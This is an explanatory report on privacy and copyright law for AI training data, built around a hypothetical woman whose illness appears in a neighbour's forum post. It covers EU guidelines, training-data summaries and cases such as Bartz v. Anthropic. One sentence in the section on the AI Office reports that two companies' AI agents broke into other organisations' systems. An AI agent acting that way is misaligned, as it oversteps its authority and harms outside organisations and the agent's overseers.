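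The gap is serious because developers can get their text from Common Crawl, which does not train language models. The draft's advice on collecting therefore does not seem to apply to Common Crawl, though the GDPR still might. A developer who starts from its archive can remove pages but can't undo the copying or withdraw copies that other people have.

EPIC's wider claim, that scraping is nearly always unlawful, is harder to accept in full. The same reasoning would put research archives, and perhaps search engines, at legal risk unless the law treated their purposes differently. But EPIC is right that, under the draft, the developer decides first whether its own interests outweigh everyone else's.

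Critics on the other side say that the board expects the impossible. Privacy World points out that the board acknowledges in its draft that developers may not know what personal data an open-ended crawl has picked up, yet asks them to define, exclude and filter it beforehand. The blog also objects to the board tying the balancing test to copyright. In one of the draft's examples, a text developer generally passes the test if it uses only sources that people have manifestly made public, leaves out copyrighted material, respects rights holders' refusals, guards against memorisation and publishes its sources. Data protection regulators don't normally rule on copyright infringement, and they lack the contracts and other evidence they would need to do so.

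The example also wrongly makes the rights holder's claim part of a test that should protect the person described. Leaving out copyrighted novels does not protect Marian Holt. The condition that people have made the content public would help her only if a developer asks who published it.

Zyte, a company that sells scraping tools, argues in *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* that turning robots.txt into a legal barrier would take power away from users and create "accidental monopolies". Zyte has a commercial interest, but it is right that a website's robots.txt file may not express its users' wishes. That is a good reason to give people their own way to refuse, but a weak reason to let developers ignore robots.txt, because the site's refusal is often the only one that exists.

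Privacy World points out that a developer can't know everything it has collected or remove it from a model afterwards, so in practice complying would largely mean keeping a good record of its filters, exclusions and responses to requests. The guidelines would thus give developers a legal reason to produce the kind of documentation that Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, although a well-documented crawl could still contain the forum post.

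Public comment on the draft closed on 30 October 2026. The July version was still the current one in early December.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. They want a new Article 88bis that would let companies process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest when they develop or operate AI, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). Many developers already rely on that ground, so the article would mainly remove doubt about whether they may.

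Commentators disagree about how much else it would remove. The Austrian privacy group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, calls the plan "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). It says the law would automatically treat an AI company's interest as outweighing people's rights, even for data they posted decades ago. The text refers to the right to object and to companies' duty to organise themselves properly, but noyb points out that both already apply to every use. Cornelißen's summary is milder, since the existing balancing test might still apply to a ground that rests on the existing legitimate-interest article. Marian Holt could then still argue that her privacy matters more than the chatbot, which she could not do if noyb is right.

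White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states kept the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Commission had wanted to narrow it, which could have put some coded data outside the regulation's scope. The legal scholar Douwe Korff welcomed the retreat from this plan but warned that attempts to revive it were continuing, according to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026).

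None of this is law yet. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the groups in the European Parliament were still far apart in early October. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states.

### Users' own posts and conversations

The scraping guidelines do not cover data that a company already holds about its own users. The usual reason for not asking for consent is that a company can't contact everyone mentioned on a web page. That reason doesn't apply to its own users, since Meta, for example, can show a message to everyone who opens Facebook.

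In 2024, Meta told Europeans that it would train its models on adults' public posts and comments, then paused the plan at the Irish regulator's request. It started training in May 2025, relying on legitimate interest as its legal basis. Meta sent users a notice linking to an objection form and included everyone who did not fill it in. It could just as easily have sent a consent form, and the most likely reason it didn't is that far fewer people would have agreed than failed to object.

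In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer association's request to stop Meta's training. The court accepted Meta's legitimate interest, partly because users could object or make their posts private. Neither option works for someone whom another user describes. Meta told people that it might still process information about them if they appeared in other users' pictures or posts, even if they had objected or had no account.

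The Irish regulator was tougher with X. In August 2024 it went to court over X's use of European users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed not to use the roughly three months of posts it had collected for this purpose. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training.

Conversations with chatbots are usually more private than public posts, and companies have increasingly trained on them by default. OpenAI trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic had promised not to train on consumers' chats without their permission, but in August 2025 it asked them to choose, with the switch already set to allow training. For users who left it on, Anthropic extended storage from 30 days to up to five years. Only the user can change these settings, even when a conversation contains someone else's personal information, such as a friend's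 illness.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises most of the large technology companies in Europe, and much of its work takes place before a product appears. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, describes its talks with companies about AI between 2021 and 2025. Companies take part voluntarily, and the regulator tries to change a product's design before any processing begins. It reports a significant increase in these talks, driven partly by generative AI. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that the regulator also believes it has secured significant improvements and expects more cases about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

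Prevention makes sense when data is hard to remove from a finished model. But the people whose data is used take no part in the talks, and one company's promise sets no precedent for its competitors. A formal decision would do more to clarify the law, though the Italian case shows how easily a decision can fail for reasons unrelated to training.

On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had dropped plans to train on what their AI agents found in users' email and messages. The regulator called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said that it breaks the GDPR. Some of the companies also promised not to train on sensitive data, and talks with them continue.

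The regulator raised the position of non-users who write to someone with an agent without knowing that it exists, and in this case it did not leave them to find out and object. If Marian Holt's neighbour had emailed the dog-walkers instead of posting on the forum, an agent connected to any of their accounts could have read about her chemotherapy. The protection still depends on where the neighbour wrote, since the same sentence on an open forum is still subject to the balancing test.

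The Council of Europe, a larger body than the European Union, has also drafted guidelines on chatbots' memory of their users, AI agents and leaks of training data. It planned to adopt them in November, according to *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026).

### Canada, California and Japan

Canada's federal privacy law has no general equivalent of legitimate interest, so a company needs consent unless a listed exception applies. The exception for publicly available information is narrow. For example, it covers information in a magazine or newspaper only if the person supplied it, and Marian Holt supplied nothing to the forum.

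Four Canadian regulators applied federal and provincial law to ChatGPT in a joint report of 6 May 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *PIPEDA Findings #2026-002* (2026). They asked, among other things, whether OpenAI, which took most of its training data from the open internet, had valid consent to use Canadians' information. They concluded that the company had broken privacy law in developing and launching ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026). OpenAI has since retired the early models. It now uses software to mask details such as names and phone numbers in the web pages and licensed text it trains on, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*.

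In Canada, a strict consent rule pushed OpenAI towards masking names but did not end training on web pages. Masking would help Marian Holt more than most of the measures in the European draft, if the software recognised her name. Some critics worry that consent rules restrict free expression. In 2025, an Alberta judge ruled in a case about the face-recognition company Clearview AI that the province's exception for public information was unconstitutionally narrow, because search engines would also need consent.

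The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the states that have passed their own mostly exempt public information. California's Consumer Privacy Act does not count information as personal if a business reasonably believes that the person or widely distributed media made it available to the general public. The exemption also covers information made available by someone the person disclosed it to, unless the person had restricted it to a specific audience. Virginia has a similar rule. So the protection of Marian Holt's diagnosis might depend on whether she asked her neighbour to keep it within the street, and a developer could not learn that from the post. Where the exemption applies, she has no right under these laws to notice, objection or deletion.

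Japan is more permissive than Europe about ordinary personal information but requires consent before a business acquires sensitive information such as medical history. Exceptions include information that the person or the press has already made public. A neighbour's post does not fit those exceptions, so Marian Holt has, in principle, a stronger claim there than in California. In June 2023, the Japanese regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive information for training without consent. It also told the company to reduce the amount of sensitive information in the data it collected and to delete any it found later. In 2025, the regulator proposed relaxing the consent rule for data that companies use only to produce statistics, a category in which it included some AI development.

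## Compulsory dataset summaries and payments to copyright holders, 2023 to 2026

A company can comply with much of data protection law by keeping good internal records, but two laws passed in 2024 require AI developers to publish information about their training data. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Article 53(1)(d) requires their makers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content on an official form. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) covers generative AI systems that the state's residents can use.

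The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the European form. The Commission wanted the summaries to help people enforce their rights, and it mentioned data protection as well as copyright. The Californian duty is in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3111*, which requires a "high-level summary" on the developer's website, from 1 January 2026, for systems released since 2022. It lists twelve topics, which Popular AI (2026), a newsletter, explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

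| Subject | European form | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Name each large public dataset and describe the others | Give the sources or owners |
| Crawled websites | Name the crawlers, describe their behaviour and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content (for small companies, 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer) | No separate question |
| Personal information | No separate question, though descriptions of datasets may mention it | State whether the datasets include it |
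| User data | State whether the company trained on conversations with the model or on data from its other products, and which products | No separate question |
| Copyright | State whether the company bought licences and how it respects opt-outs | State whether the datasets include protected material and whether the company bought or licensed them |
| Individual works or people | Not required | Not required |
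| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the act itself, though the state could probably use its unfair competition law |

The list of domains would be the most useful item for somebody like Marian Holt. For a crawl of ten million domains, a large company would have to list a million, and a busy neighbourhood forum might well be among them. But the list covers only pages that the company crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. A company that gets the same pages from Common Crawl can name Common Crawl instead of listing the domains.

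California requires developers to say whether their training data includes personal information, but it uses the definition in its Consumer Privacy Act, which excludes most of what is on open web pages. A developer could therefore truthfully answer "no" about a web crawl that contains many people's names and illnesses.

### What Marian Holt could learn about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model went on sale in Europe. Someone might read the summary to find out whether OpenAI trained the model on a post about their chemotherapy.

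She would learn that the training text exceeded 10 trillion tokens and that some of it came from Common Crawl. OpenAI also used its own crawler, GPTBot. OpenAI gives only categories of domains, including patent repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". A neighbourhood forum would fit the last category, but so would millions of other sites.

She could look up the forum's address in Common Crawl's public index. Even if she found it, she wouldn't know whether OpenAI had used that month's crawl or whether its filters had kept the page. OpenAI writes that it uses "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information", but doesn't explain which details the filters remove or how often they miss them. If she used ChatGPT, she would learn more about her own conversations, since OpenAI names the product, says it may train on users' conversations, and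 links to the controls.

Other answers are hard to interpret. The form defines a public dataset as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its kind that the company used. OpenAI reports using public datasets of text, images, audio and video, but the only one it names is Common Crawl, for text. If that answer is complete, OpenAI must have used at least 34 public image datasets, each too small to need naming. OpenAI also dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The earliest pages may come from someone else's archive, but OpenAI does not explain the date in the summary.

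OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is only a few paragraphs long and covers all the company's systems together. It gives "approximately 2018" as the start of data collection and states that some of the data "may include personal information". The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected many other developers to model their disclosures on the early ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so summaries this short could become standard.

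Asking companies directly has not worked much better. In February 2023, Peter Breunig asked OpenAI which of his personal data it had used for training, and published the exchange as *My CCPA Dialog With OpenAI*. Researchers at two California universities later sent similar requests to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. None of the replies addressed the question about training data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

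### Missing summaries and missing websites

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no company, including OpenAI, had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Some, including the French company Mistral, had not named their crawlers either, so website owners could not tell which visitors to block.

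Companies were slow to publish summaries at first. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only four summaries by January 2026, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents against up to 242 criteria. The summary for Apertus, the Swiss model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%. In it, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by stating that it follows the laws on personal information.

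These scores measure how well a company filled in the form, not how much a reader learns from it. Bria, an image-model company, scored 87% and 95%, partly because it trained only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little information. The Commission reasoned that rights holders already know about their own contracts, which is true of a picture agency but not of the people in its pictures.

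A company must publish its summary by the time it puts a new model on the European market. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, though the model came out in December 2025. The date makes sense because the Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August, when it also gained the power to restrict a model's sale, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models that were on sale before August 2025 do not need a summary until August 2027.

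The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and opened a tool for complaints, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Training data does not seem to have been the priority. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests concerned issues such as security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). That priority is understandable, because two of those companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. The office will check whether a company has completed the form properly, but not whether a particular work is in the training data.

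Elon Musk's xAI has challenged California's AB 2013 as a violation of free speech. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak about how it builds its chatbot, Grok, and that even a partial list of sources would help competitors choose their own data. California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual statements about a product. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, Popular AI reports, so the law still applies to xAI.

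xAI's argument about competitors would be stronger if the law required more. OpenAI met it, or at least tried to, without naming a single dataset. A harder question for California, which one of the appeal judges raised, is how much detail the state could demand under a law that leaves its list of topics open-ended.

### Bought books and pirated books

Rights holders have obtained more from the courts than from these summaries. In the United States, their claims depend mostly on whether the copying was fair use. Judges decide this by weighing the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

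In February 2025, in the first major ruling on AI training, Judge Stephanos Bibas found that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by using Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to build a search tool. Because the tool did not generate text and was meant to replace the service that had produced the summaries, the ruling is only a rough guide to cases about chatbots.

Two rulings that June concerned language models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup found that training on the books was fair use because its purpose was very different from that of the originals. He found that scanning purchased books was also fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

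Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, for a different reason. He thought that training without permission would often be unlawful because a model could damage the market for books by flooding it with competing text, but the authors had not provided evidence of such damage. They have since asked him for permission to appeal, pointing to conflicting rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

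In September 2026, the US Justice Department sided with OpenAI against publishers suing the company in New York, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*. The department told the court that training is fair use and a matter of national security, but the court is not bound by that view.

### $1.5 billion for 482,460 books

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated copies. US law lets the owner of a registered copyright claim between $750 and $30,000 per work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 for each of 482,460 books before legal costs. Alsup gave the agreement preliminary approval that month.

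The lowest possible award for that many books would have been $362 million and the highest $72 billion, which no company could sensibly have risked. Anthropic's settlement is about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum.

Most of the seven million files did not qualify. Some were duplicates, and each book needed an ISBN and a copyright registration made within set time limits. Many foreign and self-published authors never register their copyrights. Alsup also kept Books3 out of the class action because whoever compiled it had kept records too poor to identify the books reliably, which contributed to its authors' weaker claim.

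The agreement paid copyright holders for the piracy of their books, not for consent to training. If Anthropic had bought one second-hand copy of each book, it would have owed the authors nothing under Alsup's ruling. Anthropic's notice to users on how it collects data now lists "physical texts" among its training sources, along with web pages and other datasets.

### Licences and the price of text

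Companies have also begun to pay in advance. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Associated Press in July 2023, then others with publishers including Axel Springer, the Financial Times and News Corp. Newspapers reported that the News Corp deal was worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2024, HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 each to let Microsoft train on a book, and the publisher would receive the same amount. Authors could refuse, which makes this one of the few recent cases in which a company asked each writer beforehand.

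Most licences don't involve such a question. Reddit reportedly receives about $60 million a year from Google for access to its members' posts. Reddit's terms allow this, though members generally keep the copyright in what they write. If the company running Marian Holt's forum made a similar deal, it would earn money from the news of her chemotherapy, and neither she nor her neighbour would receive any.

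Licences also help rights holders argue that unlicensed training deprives them of sales, because they show that a working market exists. Bibas accepted that a market for training data could count. Alsup and Chhabria rejected the argument as circular, since developers owe a fee only if the law already requires them to get permission. That objection is logically sound, but it becomes less natural as more companies pay for licences.

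Some of the payments are for things other than permission to train on public web pages. OpenAI states in its European summary that it doesn't form partnerships solely to get publicly available data, and that it may be paying for private archives or the right to show articles in its products. A deal with a newspaper is therefore weak evidence that the company thinks it needed permission to train on the newspaper's open web pages.

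### The European exception

European law has no general fair use rule, but a data-mining exception in a 2019 directive allows copying for automated analysis unless the rights holder opts out. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions have a separate exception for scientific research, which rights holders can't opt out of. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and according to its preamble, this should apply wherever the training took place. This is meant to stop a company from training in a more permissive country and then selling the model in Europe.

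Legislators agreed on the exception before chatbots became popular, and rights holders have argued that it was never meant to cover chatbots. The EU's highest court may settle this in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, the court's adviser accepted that training involves copying protected works, but he saw no conflict with their normal sale and no unreasonable harm to rights holders, which supports applying the exception to training. The judges often follow such opinions but do not have to.

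The exception may not cover a model that has memorised a work. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs. The court treated the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model, which go beyond what analysis requires. A week earlier, by contrast, an English court had held that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures. Data protection regulators had similarly disagreed over whether a model contains personal data.

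### Why authors were paid and Marian Holt was not

Suppose Marian Holt's neighbour had published a memoir with a chapter on Holt's illness, and the book was in one of the pirate libraries. The neighbour and the publisher could share about $3,100. Holt would get nothing, though the chapter might have harmed her more than the copying harmed them.

One likely reason is that books are easy to identify. A title and a standard number were enough to match a file with its owner, and the Bartz settlement has a public list of works that authors can search. Nobody has a comparable list of the people in a web crawl. Authors also had publishers and professional bodies to represent them, licences from which a price could be estimated, and fixed damages they could claim without proving a loss.

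Privacy cases about face scans help show which of these advantages matters most. An Illinois law lets people claim $1,000 or $5,000 when a company scans their face without consent. The table compares two cases under that law with Bartz and with Italy's fine against OpenAI.

| Case | What the company used | Outcome | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | Scans of faces in users' photographs | $650 million | About 1.6 million users who claimed |
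| OpenAI in Italy, 2024 | Personal data, including training data | €15 million fine, annulled in 2026 | The Italian state, if the fine had stood |
| Clearview AI, 2025 | Scans of faces in photographs from the web | A 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million | People who claimed |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, 2025 | Pirated books | $1.5 billion | Authors and publishers |

People in photographs can evidently win money, even from a company that scraped the web and had no dealings with them. They had no professional body and no going rate for a face scan, but like the authors, they had a law with fixed damages. Fixed damages also help claimants organise, because lawyers will assemble thousands of small claims if each has a known minimum value.

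The comparison rests on very few cases, and identification still matters. Facebook could find its users through their accounts. People in Clearview's database were harder to trace, and the company had too little money to pay them in cash. A claimant in a text case would have to show that a particular post was in the training data, which the published summaries don't reveal.

Europeans can claim compensation under the GDPR, but they must show that they suffered damage. In a 2024 case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made this easier by accepting that loss of control over one's data can be enough. It suggested that around €100 might be appropriate compensation. Few people would sue for that amount alone, and Marian Holt would first need to prove that a developer had her data. In most American states she would have no claim, because the privacy laws exempt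 public information.

Fixed damages explain less about the position of writers, many of whom are nearly as badly placed as she is. Her neighbour owns the copyright in the forum post, if it is long enough to have any, but is very unlikely to have registered it. In practice, the divide is between owners of registered or licensed works and everyone else, rather than between writers and the people they write about.

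Many people described in a text would also prefer a remedy other than money. For Marian Holt, a filter that reliably removed her name would probably be worth more than €100. Privacy regulators usually order or negotiate changes rather than payments. In Britain, ten leading developers made or promised changes to their data protection practices after the regulator intervened, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. But a payment of $1.5 billion gives other companies a reason to check where their books came from, and no privacy case about training text has yet given them a comparable reason to check that text for information about people's illnesses.

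### Lawsuits and secrecy

The same large damages give companies a reason to disclose less. In February 2023, Meta listed Books3 among the training data for its first LLaMA model, and authors cited that disclosure when they sued Meta in July. Meta released Llama 2 later that month without listing its sources. The lawsuit came too late to be the only reason for that omission, and OpenAI had already withheld GPT-4's sources in March, citing competition and safety. But after 2023, a lawyer advising any developer could cite Meta's experience as a reason to withhold sources.

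The California Legislature considered requiring more precise disclosure in *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), which would have let a copyright owner sue for at least $1,000 per violation if a developer did not provide a list of the owner's works in its training data. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, Mullin (2025) explains that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill as a threat to small developers and welcomed its postponement. OpenAI urged the state's lawmakers in December 2025 not to impose such a duty, Wu (2025) reports in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*. The bill would not have helped the people described in the works.

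Small developers reasonably object that matching trillions of tokens to individual owners would be expensive. A list of domains would cost much less, because a crawler has to record the addresses it visits anyway. Developers more likely leave it out because other people could use it against them. A fine for an incomplete summary can reach 3% of turnover, but a company may expect a complete one to bring lawsuits that cost more.

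Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose information they would never publish. Court proceedings, not a datasheet or an official summary, revealed how many pirated books Anthropic had downloaded and how it scanned the printed ones. But a claimant usually needs some evidence of copying to reach that stage. In the Hungarian case, Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. A list of crawled domains might have settled whether it had.
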